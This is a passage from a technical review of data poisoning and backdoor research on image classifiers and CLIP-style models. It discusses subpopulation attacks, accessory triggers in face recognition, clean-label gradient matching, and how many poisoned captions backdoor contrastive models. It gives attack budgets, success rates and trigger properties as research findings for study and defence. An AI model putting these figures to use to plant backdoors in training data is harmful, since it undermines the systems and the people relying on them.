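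The reason is easiest to see in two dimensions. If a group lies at the edge of its class, tilting the dividing line slightly can misclassify the group and almost nothing else. If other members of the class surround the group, no straight line can cut it off without misclassifying many of them too, and training on those correctly labelled points counteracts the poisoning. In one of the well-separated datasets, two groups were similar in size, about equally far from the dividing line, and classified perfectly before the attack, yet attacking one took only half as many poisoned points as attacking the other.

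By this measure, green cars should be an easy target for a large image classifier. The networks that Sun and colleagues trained with relabelled green cars lost at most three points of overall accuracy, so a network can evidently classify green cars as frogs and still classify most other images correctly.

Rose and colleagues measured the number of poisoned points as a share of the whole dataset. If an attack always required the same α, larger groups would have needed a larger share, and difficulty would have risen with size. Difficulty did not rise with size, so α is a poor guide to the poison budget for linear models. In these models, the correctly labelled points that counteract the attack can belong to neighbouring groups, which α leaves out. A network flexible enough to treat the group separately may behave differently.

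Rose and colleagues found a similar pattern in Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They defined 4,338 groups by up to three attributes, such as occupation and education, and attacked the people in them who earned less. In 2,736 of these groups, the attack required at least one poisoned point. Loss difference again predicted how hard a group was to attack, but size and clean accuracy did not.

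They also looked for an explanation that a person could recognize. Among groups of similar size that the clean classifier got entirely right, the attack tended to be easier when more people with the same attributes earned over $50,000, because these people already have the label the attacker wants. But the difficulty of the attack still varied widely among groups that were alike in this respect. Among women in clerical jobs, the attacker needed poison equal to 7% of the dataset for those the census listed as "not in family", but only 2% for those listed as "unmarried".

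These difficulty scores are upper limits, because a better attack might need less poison. The choice of target classifier alone made a large difference. For one group, the attack needed 87 poison points with a well-chosen target and 647 with a poorly chosen one.

Research on single images suggests that a similar idea applies to neural networks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained 100 clean networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded how often each test image got the right label during training. They then attacked the images that were most and least often labeled correctly, slightly altering 1% of the training images without changing any labels. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the images most often labeled correctly and 93.83% on those least often labeled correctly.

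Some of that gap may come from unstable images that clean networks already misclassified as the attacker wanted. But stability also predicted the outcome among airplanes that the clean network classified with over 98% confidence at the end of training, so final confidence is not a substitute for stability. Xu and colleagues also measured how far a clean network's parameters must move, in one step, before it gives an image the wrong label. This measure resembles loss difference, and it usually predicted which wrong labels were easier to plant. Stability did not consistently predict success on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and fewer images in each. The researchers think their networks had not learned that dataset well enough for the measure to work.

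### Larger networks

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fragile Giants* that larger models are more vulnerable to subpopulation attacks because they can bend their decision boundary around a group, which a straight boundary cannot do. They expect a model with more capacity to classify an image based more on the labels of its group and less on the rest of the data. In a two-dimensional demonstration at α = 2, the attack barely moved the boundary of a logistic regression, while a network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary to include the poisoned group.

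Jagielski and colleagues found more damage in VGG-16 than in their small network, but the two also differed in design and pretraining. Gupta and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using similar models of several sizes. They ran 1,626 attacks on three datasets: Adult, CivilComments (internet comments) and CelebA (celebrity photographs). For CelebA, they trained ResNet18 (11 million parameters), ResNet50 (26 million) and ResNet101 (45 million) to recognize gender, using 162,770 training images.

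Their attacker relabels existing images instead of adding new ones. In a group of s images, reaching a given α requires

relabelled images = αs / (1 + α)

which is half the group at α = 1, two thirds at α = 2 and four fifths at α = 4.

| Dataset | Extra damage to the largest model at α = 1 | Extra damage to the largest model at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | 27% | 45% |
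| CelebA | 0% | 22% |

These percentages compare the damage to the largest model with the damage to the smallest. For Adult and CivilComments, they clearly support the argument. The evidence for images is weaker because it comes from nine groups and three networks, and model size made no difference at α = 1. Still, it agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding in federated learning that wider versions of VGG-9 learned a backdoor more easily.

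Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. Accuracy on one group of 314 comments fell by 2 points in the smallest language model and by 82 in a larger one. For the largest groups, model size made almost no difference. The smallest groups were hard to damage in any model, and accuracy on them fell by an average of 4 points in CivilComments and 9 in CelebA. Gupta and colleagues conclude that attacks on small groups defined by annotations appear infeasible, because the model does not generalize the false labels to the whole group.

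That conclusion conflicts with the green-car results. The smallest CelebA groups had a few hundred training images each, while Sun and colleagues relabelled perhaps 35 green cars and reported complete success. However, Sun and colleagues left no correct labels in place, and green paint is much simpler and easier to see than the combination of attributes that defines a CelebA group. The smallest group consisted of older, slim people with blond hair, pale skin and no beard, and a network has to recognize all five attributes together to tell this group from the others.

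The way Gupta and colleagues changed the labels probably matters too. They reversed the label of each selected photograph, so in a group of both sexes, men became "female" and women became "male". To reproduce those labels on new faces, the network has to recognize the person's gender and then reverse its answer, but only for members of the group. An attribute backdoor is easier to learn because the network gives the same answer whenever the attribute is present. At α = 1, half the men and half the women in a group have the wrong label, so the group's labels carry no information about gender and the network can learn it only from the other photographs. That could explain why the larger networks were no more vulnerable at that rate.

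The CivilComments task was to detect toxic comments. Each group contained either only toxic or only harmless comments, so every false label in a group was the same, as in an attribute backdoor. At α = 2, one group of 5,541 comments lost 79 points on average across the models. Gupta and colleagues explain the variation between datasets differently: a network receives the attributes of an Adult or CivilComments group directly in its input but has to infer a person's age or hair colour from pixels. Both explanations could be right, and repeating the CelebA attack with a single false label for each group would help to separate them.

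### Age groups in chest X-rays

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained DenseNet121, a standard image classifier, to detect signs of pneumonia in about 18,500 chest X-rays. In each experiment, they picked a group of patients by recorded age, sex or both and changed between 5% and 100% of its "pneumonia" labels to "no finding".

The main measure was the false negative rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the classifier misses. Because "no finding" is both the only wrong answer for these patients and the label the attacker wants, the false negative rate within the targeted group is the same as the attack success rate. A clean classifier also misses some patients, so the rate is above zero even without an attack.

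Kulkarni and colleagues scored each group's vulnerability by how strongly the gap between its false negative rate and the overall rate grew as they changed more labels. Patients aged 0 to 20 had the highest score of the age groups, at 3.85, and those aged 40 to 60 had the lowest, at 0.94. The same two groups came first and last in two other network designs. (The researchers left out patients over 80 because there were too few.)

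The youngest group had about 1,070 training images, or 6% of the total, so a fairly small annotated group can be vulnerable when all the false labels are the same. The attack still took a lot of relabelling. With half of the group's pneumonia labels changed, the classifier missed pneumonia in these patients slightly less often than in patients overall. The group's false negative rate exceeded the overall rate only when the researchers changed three quarters of those labels, and then by 5 percentage points.

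Whether smaller groups are generally more vulnerable depends on how vulnerability is measured. Kulkarni and colleagues tried three versions of their score. Two had strong negative rank correlations with group size (−0.87 and −0.89), while the version they adopted had a weak positive correlation (0.34) that could easily be due to chance. All three compare a group with the whole population or with the population's trend, and the population includes the group. Serious damage to a large group therefore raises the overall error rate and makes the gap look smaller. This can't fully explain the low score for people aged 40 to 60, who made up 44% of the training images, because women made up the same share and scored 3.91.

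In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) pursue a related aim with tabular data. They add false records to widen the gap between a classifier's decisions for two groups.

The effect carried over to X-rays from two other collections. For patients aged 60 to 80, the vulnerability score was 2.54 on the original test images and 2.45 and 2.41 on the other two sets. The attack also affected similar patients outside the targeted group. When Kulkarni and colleagues targeted ages 60 to 80, patients aged 40 to 60 had a score of 1.74, higher than when they were the target themselves. An average over everyone outside the targeted group can hide this harm, because the extra errors may fall mostly on the patients most similar to those targeted.

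## Glasses and other accessories in face images

Anyone can choose when to trigger a backdoor by putting on or taking off a pair of glasses, whereas patients under 20 can't change their age group and most owners of green cars will never repaint them. Most research on accessories as triggers concerns face recognition, and the usual example is a door that opens only for certain employees. If the network has learned to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one of those employees, an intruder who wears them can get in.

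In many of the experiments, though, researchers used software to add the accessory to photographs, including those used in the final test. Such experiments demonstrate a pattern backdoor, whereas to demonstrate an attribute backdoor, researchers have to photograph people who are actually wearing the object.

### Real glasses on five people

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) ran both kinds of test in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer face recognition network, on about 600,000 YouTube video frames of 1,283 people. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target label a probability above 0.85.

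The paper is best known for finding that about 50 poisoned images are enough for a success rate of around 90%, but that result comes from pictures of glasses pasted onto faces. The researchers pasted a picture of sunglasses or reading glasses onto 57 faces, gave all 57 the same wrong name, and tested the network on other faces with the same picture added. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed the same. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced the sunglasses attack, also with pasted glasses, and reported 100% success.

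Those 57 images made up less than 0.01% of the training set. But the dataset averaged about 470 images per person, so they would have been about a ninth of the images labeled with a typical target's name.

For the test with real glasses, the researchers photographed five friends from five angles in a pair of black sunglasses and again in a pair of red-framed reading glasses. They then tested one friend at a time. For each test, they added the 20 photographs of the other four friends in the same glasses to the training set, labelled as the target person, along with up to 180 edited images. They tested the network on the five photographs of the remaining friend, whose face the network had not been trained on.

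Results varied widely between people. When the edited images showed only faint copies of the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images (20 real and 20 edited) were enough for the attack to work on every photograph of two of the friends. For each of the other three, the attack still failed on at least one photograph with 200 poisoned images. The attack worked less well with reading glasses. Even when the edited images showed the glasses at full opacity, 200 poisoned images made DeepID misidentify one friend in only two of five photographs. In VGG-Face, a larger network in which the researchers retrained only the last layer, 40 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work on four of that friend's five photographs.

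The figure of about 50 images therefore doesn't carry over reliably from pasted glasses to real ones. Each person was also tested on only five photographs, and five successes out of five are consistent with a true rate as low as about 55%. The friends were presumably not among the 1,283 people in the dataset, so the backdoor did not have to override a correct name. Because the friends wore glasses in every photograph, the network may have relied partly on something else the photographs shared, such as the camera or the room.

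### Seven objects on ten faces

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested people the networks were trained to recognize. Ten volunteers posed for 535 photographs without accessories and 2,670 with one of seven objects. The researchers labelled some of the accessory photographs as one volunteer, the target, and retrained the last two layers of three face recognition networks. They repeated this with each volunteer as the target and averaged the results.

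The table gives the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on photographs without the object, when a quarter of the training data was poisoned.

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 10% / 100% | 10% / 99% | 10% / 100% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% / 98% | 98% / 90% | 96% / 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 92% |
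| Tattoo, filled in | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 93% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 95% / 97% | 81% / 94% |
| Bandana | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 98% / 94% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% / 92% | 58% / 89% | 85% / 63% |

The clean networks' 10% is presumably because one volunteer in ten was the target. Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on normal accuracy as negligible, which is true of sunglasses, but the stickers and tattoos lowered ResNet50's accuracy by nine points.

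They conclude that an attacker must poison 15% to 25% of the training data. Those shares are large mainly because the dataset was small. With about 428 clean training photographs, 15% and 25% correspond to roughly 76 and 143 poisoned ones. Each volunteer had about 43 clean training photographs, so at the 25% rate the poisoned photographs outnumbered the target's clean ones by more than three to one. No clean photograph showed a volunteer wearing one of the objects, so the relative poisoning rate α is undefined.

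In a harder test, the researchers added 65 public figures to the dataset and made one of them the target, while the attacker could contribute photographs of only the ten volunteers. Sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time, the bandana 98% and the tattoos 97% and 99%. The success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape.

Earrings were the only trigger that clearly failed. Even with 40% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded only 80% of the time in VGG16, and normal accuracy fell to 75%. A likely reason for the lost accuracy is that the network barely detected the earrings. The poisoned photographs would then act as ordinary faces with wrong names, and training on them would teach the network to give the target's name to people without earrings too. That would also explain why earrings seemed to work better in DenseNet, which misidentified 37% of ordinary photographs.

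Wenger and colleagues attribute the failure to position. Size seemed an unlikely cause, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. To test position separately, they used image editing to move the earrings around the picture, trained three networks for each position, and found that success fell as the earrings moved away from the centre of the face. Other objects followed the same pattern in VGG16:

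| Object | Success on the face | Success off the face |
|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% |

This is good evidence because the object stayed the same and only its position changed. However, the effect may be specific to networks like these. All three had learned from millions of photographs to recognize people by their facial features, and the researchers left most of their layers unchanged. A network trained from scratch might be more sensitive to the edge of the picture.

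### Poison with correct labels

All the attacks above relied on training images labeled with false names. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) studied accessories as triggers for clean-label poisoning. They published a revised version at AAAI in 2026.

This backdoor is narrower than the previous ones because it is meant to make the network misidentify only one person, the source, as the target, and only when the source wears the accessory. The attacker takes some photographs of the target, keeps the correct name on them, and slightly changes their pixels. An algorithm chooses the changes so that training on these photographs moves the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on mislabelled photographs of the source in sunglasses. Nobody in the altered photographs wears the accessory, although its outline appeared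 in some of them when the researchers amplified the changes.

Dao, Doan and Wong trained a ResNet50 on photographs of ten volunteers and 90 public figures in the conference version of *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*. They poisoned 30 images, which was 10% of the target's photographs and 0.29% of the training data. The table compares simpler attacks with the one of their three methods that was most successful overall. Every attack was tested on photographs of the source person wearing real sunglasses.

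| Poisoned images | Label | Success, last layer retrained | Success, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target wearing sunglasses | Correct | 0% | 0% |
| Source with pasted sunglasses | False | 72.7% | 17.3% |
| Source wearing sunglasses | False | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Target without sunglasses, pixels altered | Correct | 95.2% | 99.1% |

Adding correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses had no effect, presumably because they did not train the network to ignore the source's face. Altering the pixels worked about as well as using false labels. A fake beard gave similar results with 26 images.

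These figures could be slightly too high, because the test included photographs that the researchers had used to prepare the poison. The 2024 version tested on separate photographs, and the same general method succeeded 97.8% to 100% of the time for five pairs of source and target, again with 10% of the target's photographs altered.

Clean-label poisoning typically takes more images than poisoning with false labels, but this comparison can't show whether it did here. Both methods came close to 100% success with 30 images, and false labels might have needed fewer. In a harder test in the same paper, the researchers retrained the whole network and tried to make it classify photographs of a cat with a tennis ball as a koala. Using correct labels didn't make the attack noticeably less effective for the same number of images. With 27 poisoned images, correctly labeled images with altered pixels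 succeeded 75.3% of the time and falsely labeled images 73.0%. With a phone as the trigger and 30 images, the figures were 61.5% and 56.4%.

The attacker does need more information and access. Dao and colleagues assume an attacker who can see and alter the training data, has photographs of the source with the accessory, and knows which type of network the developers will use. Knowing the network type mattered a great deal in the tennis-ball task, where poison prepared for only one type succeeded at most 2.4% of the time in another. Poison prepared for several types at once succeeded more often.

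The 2024 version also tested larger datasets, increasing the number of people from 100 to 400 and the total number of images from 6,227 to 15,227 while keeping the number of poisoned images the same. The success rate changed little for three of the five pairs but fell from 93% to 52% and 59% for the other two, though the researchers describe the effect as minimal. A fixed number of poisoned images was therefore not always enough as the dataset grew, even though the share of the target's photographs that were altered hadn't changed.

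### Similar objects and other wearers

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed needs a backdoor that other people's accessories don't trigger. Chen and colleagues tested their networks with glasses that differed from those in the poisoned images and reported that none triggered the backdoor. Dao and colleagues got results less favorable to the attacker in the 2024 version of the clean-label study, which measured two kinds of accidental misidentification.

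| Trigger | Source wearing a similar object | Other people wearing the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| Sunglasses | 0.7% | 13.9% |

The first column depends on which objects count as similar. The researchers picked three similar objects for each accessory and acknowledge that the choice was subjective. For sunglasses they included a headband, which looks much less like the trigger than another pair of sunglasses would. The 0.7% figure may therefore understate the risk from ordinary eyewear.

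The second column gives the errors for wearers the backdoor was not intended for. Changing the attack's objective reduced these errors to 3.9% for the beard and 2.5% for sunglasses, but hardly affected the errors with similar objects. The attacks by Chen and colleagues and by Wenger and colleagues were meant to work for anyone who wore the trigger. If the trigger were a popular accessory, it would cause errors whenever an innocent person wore it, and their complaints could expose the attack.

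### Accessories in federated learning

Two federated-learning studies by the same team also used accessories, but added them to both the training and test images with image-editing software. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) added black sunglasses to photographs of celebrities and labelled the edited photographs "black hair". The classifier had to distinguish black, blond, brown and grey hair. Two of the eight participants were malicious, with 300 edited photographs each, so 7.5% of the 8,000 training images were poisoned.

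Their attack, SABLE, changes how malicious participants train so that their updates are harder for a server to filter out. The researchers compared it with a plain attack in which these participants trained on the edited photographs in the usual way and didn't scale up their updates.

| Network and server | Plain attack | SABLE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, plain averaging | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| VGG-16, plain averaging | 91.6% | 91.7% |
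| ResNet18, Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% |
| VGG-16, Multi-Krum | 79.1% | 94.5% |

The relevant case for centralized training is the plain attack with plain averaging. Every participant took part in every round and made one pass over its data, which is much closer to training on one pooled dataset than the 2018 green-car experiment was. The same 600 photographs would likely also plant a backdoor in a model trained on pooled data, though perhaps with a different success rate. SABLE's advantage against Multi-Krum does not apply to centralized training, nor does the finding that its success rose with the proportion of malicious participants, reaching 100% when four out of ten were malicious.

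Herath and colleagues left real accessories to future work, and earlier evidence on whether these would trigger such a backdoor is mixed. Wenger and colleagues trained networks on photographs with sunglasses and bandanas edited in, and found that the real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the edited ones. But they poisoned up to 40% of the data and retrained only the last two layers. In the clean-label study, 30 mislabelled photographs with pasted sunglasses gave a success rate of 17.3% on real sunglasses when the whole network was retrained. The federated studies used an amount of poison between these two, and their editing software produced more natural pictures than pasting does.

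The results are also harder to interpret because the experiment had no control for image editing. All the photographs with sunglasses, but none of the ordinary ones, had gone through the editing software, so the network may have learned to recognize traces of the editing. Edited photographs without an accessory would have tested this. The paper also doesn't report how often a clean network labelled people in black sunglasses as black-haired.

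Traces of editing are a weaker explanation for the colour effect in *Color Matters*, the team's other study, because that study compared black and white versions of the same accessory on the same photographs. Without a defence, colour made the largest difference for masks on blond people when the target label was "black". The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time with black masks and 91.3% with white ones. The colour closer to the target label also did better in all four comparisons that used SABLE and Multi-Krum.

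However, Herath and colleagues tested only black hair labelled "blond" and blond hair labelled "black", so the colour that matched the target also always contrasted with the person's own hair. Either the match or the contrast could explain the result. Testing both colours on brown-haired people, with "black" and then "blond" as the target, would help separate the two explanations, because the person's own hair would stay the same.

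The colour effect probably also applies to centralized training, at least in the tests with plain averaging. In those tests, the malicious participants used an ordinary training loss, and edited photographs made up 6% of the training images. Neither study repeated the comparison on pooled data.

### Size, contrast and rarity

Larger accessories are often easier to learn, but the evidence that size alone matters is weak. Chen and colleagues tried to test this directly by varying the size of the same pasted glasses, but they describe the results inconsistently. For faint sunglasses with 57 poisoned images, they report in one passage that the large and medium versions had success rates above 90%, and in another that the small and medium versions did.

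The 2024 clean-label study compared seven accessories on two pairs of people, using smaller pixel changes than in its most successful tests.

| Accessory | Researchers' description | Success, first pair | Success, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face mask | Big, on the face | 93.7% | 58.5% |
| Sunglasses | Big, on the face | 46.6% | 25.3% |
| Fake beard | Medium, on the face | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Headband | Medium, on the face | 8.3% | 0.0% |
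| Hat | Medium, off the face | 62.8% | 19.7% |
| Sticker | Small, on the face | 0.0% | 65.1% |
| Earrings | Small, off the face | 10.8% | 1.6% |

Earrings again worked poorly, but neither size nor position predicts the rest of the results. The fake beard worked better than the larger sunglasses for both pairs, and the hat worked better than the headband. The sticker failed completely for one pair and worked fairly well for the other. These objects also differ in colour and shape, so the table can't isolate the effect of size.

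Some of the variation probably depends on which features the accessory hides. Dao and colleagues used sunglasses as the trigger and compared two people as sources for the same target. A clean network recognized the first person mainly by the area around the eyes and the second mainly by the right cheek. The attack succeeded 99.0% of the time for the first person and 86.8% for the second. But a trigger doesn't have to cover important features, since small stickers worked almost perfectly for Wenger and colleagues.

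Chen and colleagues tested the effect of contrast more cleanly, by making the pasted glasses fainter in the poisoned images but keeping them at full strength in the test. With medium black-framed glasses, 57 full-strength images gave a success rate of around 90%, whereas 115 faint ones gave only 22%. With purple sunglasses of the same size, 57 images were enough for about 90%, whether faint or full-strength. The researchers suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. Contrast may therefore matter most when the object is thin.

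Rarity is harder to assess because its effect depends on who wears the accessory in the clean data. Correctly labelled photographs of other people in glasses should weaken the backdoor, but photographs of the target in glasses may strengthen it. Dao and colleagues found such a case in their own dataset, where one volunteer wore black eyeglasses in most photographs. A clean ResNet50 misclassified 26% of the photographs of another person in sunglasses as that volunteer.

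The attack was also much easier for this pair of people. When correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses made up 10% of the target's images, the success rate averaged 81.5%. Adding such photographs had no effect for four other pairs.

The researchers then removed the 34 photographs of the target that most resembled the source in sunglasses. The attack's success rate fell from 61.5% to 6.0%, while removing 34 photographs at random raised it to 70.0%. This is fairly direct evidence that the target's own glasses helped the attack, although the removed photographs probably included some that the attacker had added.

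None of these studies kept the poisoned images fixed and varied how many other people wore the accessory in correctly labeled photographs, to test how its rarity in clean data affects the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues had no such photographs of their volunteers, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Herath and colleagues report how many people in their clean data wore glasses.

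## Single images and chosen concepts in large datasets

An attacker doesn't need a trigger to make a classifier mislabel one known picture. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, give the example of an attacker who wants a security system to label one particular bag as safe from its image. They assume that a person checks the training labels, which rules out adding a picture of the bag labeled "safe". Their attack is clean-label, and the picture of the bag never enters the training set.

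### Matching a gradient

If developers did train on the mislabelled bag, its gradient would move the network's parameters towards the answer "safe". The attack imitates that gradient. It slightly alters the pixels in pictures of other bags, all correctly labelled "safe", so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction:

direction of Σ ∇ℓ(altered picture i, correct label) ≈ direction of ∇ℓ(target picture, false label)

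Each training step on the altered pictures then also lowers the loss for the false answer on the target picture. The gradients only have to match in direction, because their size varies a lot during training. Dao and colleagues' clean-label attack with sunglasses works on the same principle.

Geiping and colleagues proved that a training step lowers the loss on the false label if the gradients are aligned and the step is small enough. The condition is

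η · C < cos γ · ‖∇ℓ_target‖ / ‖∇ℓ_train‖

where γ is the angle between the two gradients and C limits how quickly the target gradient can change. (The published theorem has the fraction upside down, but the proof has it the right way up.) The theorem assumes alignment throughout training, whereas the attacker aligns the gradients for one finished network and has to hope that the alignment carries over to another. Even with perfect alignment, training might settle at a point where the picture still gets its correct label. In practice, the alignment stayed positive throughout the training of a poisoned ResNet-18, while in a clean one it became negative.

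Geiping and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 by altering 500 images, or 1% of the training set. They tried ten target pictures, each on eight newly trained ResNet-18s, and the networks gave the chosen false label 90% of the time. On a harder benchmark, with 100 targets and smaller pixel changes, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18. On VGG11, it succeeded only 8% of the time when the attacker prepared the images with a ResNet-18, and 35% when the attacker used several types of network.

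The attack also worked on ImageNet, where altering 0.05% of the images was enough in eight cases out of ten. All the altered images come from the class whose label the attacker wants, and an average ImageNet class is 0.1% of the data. To get one photograph of an otter classified as a Labrador retriever, the attacker would therefore have to alter about half of the Labrador images. By comparison, 500 images are a tenth of a class on CIFAR-10.

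### Thirty targets at once

Jagielski and colleagues used the same method on 30 CIFAR-10 pictures at a time, again with 500 altered images. In 24 attacks, the 30 targets came from one cluster in a clean network's internal representation, and in another 24 they were chosen at random from one class. The table shows the share of targets that the poisoned networks misclassified, averaged over eight networks per attack.

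| Attacks | Targets from one cluster | Random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful | 95.1% | 30.0% |
| Mean of best 5 | 38.2% | 15.3% |
| Mean of best 10 | 26.4% | 11.4% |
| Mean of all 24 | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On average, the networks misclassified about four of the 30 clustered pictures and two of the 30 random ones. The gap comes entirely from the more successful attacks. The averages in the table imply that the other 14 attacks of each kind misclassified about 4% of their targets. Without the best attack of each kind, the overall means would be 9.8% for clustered targets and 6.2% for random ones.

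The poison may not have caused some of these errors. Clean networks also misclassify some CIFAR-10 pictures, and a cluster could consist of pictures that were already difficult to classify. Jagielski and colleagues did not report how many of the targets a clean network misclassified.

A second test used a more demanding method and gave a similar result. The attacker altered just one training image to make a network misclassify 30 photographs of dogs. In the five most successful of ten attacks, the network misclassified an average of 60% of the dogs when the photographs came from a cluster, and 24% when they were selected at random.

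The likely reason is that similar pictures produce similar gradients, so a change that works against one tends to work against the rest. This suggests that a rare group is easy to attack if the network represents its members similarly. The results do not show that rarity itself helps, because the researchers did not choose clusters for being rare and every attack had 30 targets. The network's representations of green cars photographed from all sides, for example, might be no more alike than those of a random sample of cars. The attacker also had all 30 pictures in advance, so the test does not measure success on unseen members of a group.

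### Three captions for one picture

The smallest budgets come from models that learn from captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trained on pictures and captions from the web instead of a fixed list of labels. One network f turns a picture x into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network g does the same for a caption c. Training makes the product f(x)·g(c) large when the picture and caption belong together and small when they don't. To classify a picture, the user writes a description for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the best match:

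label = the k for which f(x)·g(description k) is largest

This is called zero-shot classification, because it requires no labelled examples of the classes.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained contrastive models on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million captioned pictures. They tested two attacks. The first added copies of a single target picture to the training data, with captions that described something else. The second put a small checkerboard patch on many different pictures and gave each one a caption about the target label.

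| What the model should misclassify | Poisoned pairs | Share of the data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known picture | 3 of 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |
| One known picture | 15 of 15 million | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Any picture with the patch | 300 of 3 million | 0.01% | 50% |

The second row comes from a larger dataset, YFCC. Each success rate is based on about 32 trained models, so the difference between 40% and 20% could be due to chance.

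The patch took a hundred times as many pairs as the single picture because it is harder to learn. The target picture was in the training data, so the model only had to memorise a false caption for it. Carlini and Terzis relied on the tendency of models like CLIP to overfit, which means doing much better on their training data than on new data. Memorising wouldn't help with the patch, because the model had to learn that a square covering less than 1% of a picture outweighs everything else in it, even in pictures it has never seen. When the model learned this, two unrelated pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs of pictures.

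The position of the patch also mattered. With 75 poisoned pairs, a patch always in the same corner had a clear effect, while one in random positions had almost none. Above roughly 300 pairs, random positions gave a much stronger backdoor than a fixed corner. A more varied trigger therefore seems to need more examples before the model learns it at all.

Carlini and Terzis did not test a natural attribute, and it is unclear whether one would need more than 300 pairs. Green paint varies in size, position and lighting, and correctly captioned pictures of green cars would contradict the false captions. But a model has to learn to recognize green paint anyway, whereas it has to learn the patch from scratch.

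The three pairs also can't be compared directly with the 500 images that Geiping and colleagues altered. Carlini and Terzis let the attacker put the target picture into the training data with a false caption, which Geiping and colleagues did not allow. Carlini and Terzis argue that captioned data makes poisoning harder because the attacker cannot assign a label and can only pull the picture's embedding towards certain captions, and training may adjust the captions' embeddings instead. They also argue that it makes poisoning easier because nobody checks the captions.

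With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million, but with 75 it weakened once the dataset passed a million. Larger models were also easier to poison, consistent with what Wang and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues found for other kinds of poisoning. The backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters, worked in some with 5 million, and worked every time in models with about 30 million.

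### Newer counts for captioned data

In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), success against a single image stopped improving at 35 poisoned pairs per target. This is consistent with the earlier result, because three pairs gave 40% success there, while 35 is the number that gives the maximum effect. In the paper's tests of text triggers, a single word needed 75 poisoned pairs and a whole sentence needed 250 before the attacker's intended result appeared among the model's top five more than 80% of the time.

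*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, still treats Carlini and Terzis's experiments as the foundation for this research. It emphasizes that the poison changes the embeddings and can therefore affect any classifier later built on them. The original results only partly support this. When the attack on a single picture fooled zero-shot classification, it also fooled a classifier trained on the embeddings, but the patch sometimes fooled only zero-shot classification.

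Using very few poisoned samples can also make an attack easier to detect. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found that poisoned pairs lie in unusually sparse regions of CLIP's representation because there are so few of them. A detector based on this finding searched Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four graphics processors and identified the poisoned pairs almost perfectly. Poisoned pictures with a natural attribute might be harder to detect this way if many clean pictures of the same thing lie near them in the representation.

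### Concepts that CLIP already recognizes

Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C2 Attack*, used CLIP for something much closer to an attribute backdoor. They took a finished CLIP image encoder, added a layer that outputs class labels, and fine-tuned the result on an ordinary labelled dataset. The trigger was a concept such as "snow" or "engine". A separate tool gave every training image a score for how strongly CLIP's internal representation expressed that concept. The attacker then gave the target label to the highest-scoring 1% of images and left their pixels alone. In terms of the filter function,

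F(x) = 1 if c(x) ≥ σ, and 0 otherwise

where c(x) is the concept score and σ is the cut-off for the top 1%.

| Dataset | Relabelled images | Success rate, ten concepts | Accuracy, poisoned | Accuracy, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 100% | 96.4–97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 93.5–96.4% | 83.6–85.1% | 85.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1,000 | 90.0–93.6% | 73.7–76.2% | 76.6% |

An appendix gives the poisoning rate as 99%, which is presumably the percentile of the cut-off. In a test of 30 concepts on CIFAR-10, including "snow" and "sand", the attack succeeded at least 97.9% of the time with every concept. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole training process, but they describe ordinary fine-tuning on a relabelled dataset, so someone who could change only the labels might do about as well.

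When the budget on CIFAR-10 was cut to 0.1%, or 50 images, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time for all three concepts tested. This result is less impressive because a smaller budget changes the cut-off σ so that only images expressing the concept more strongly count as carrying the trigger. If the same cut-off applies to the test set, about ten of its 10,000 images would qualify, and ten successes out of ten rule out only true success rates below about 74%.

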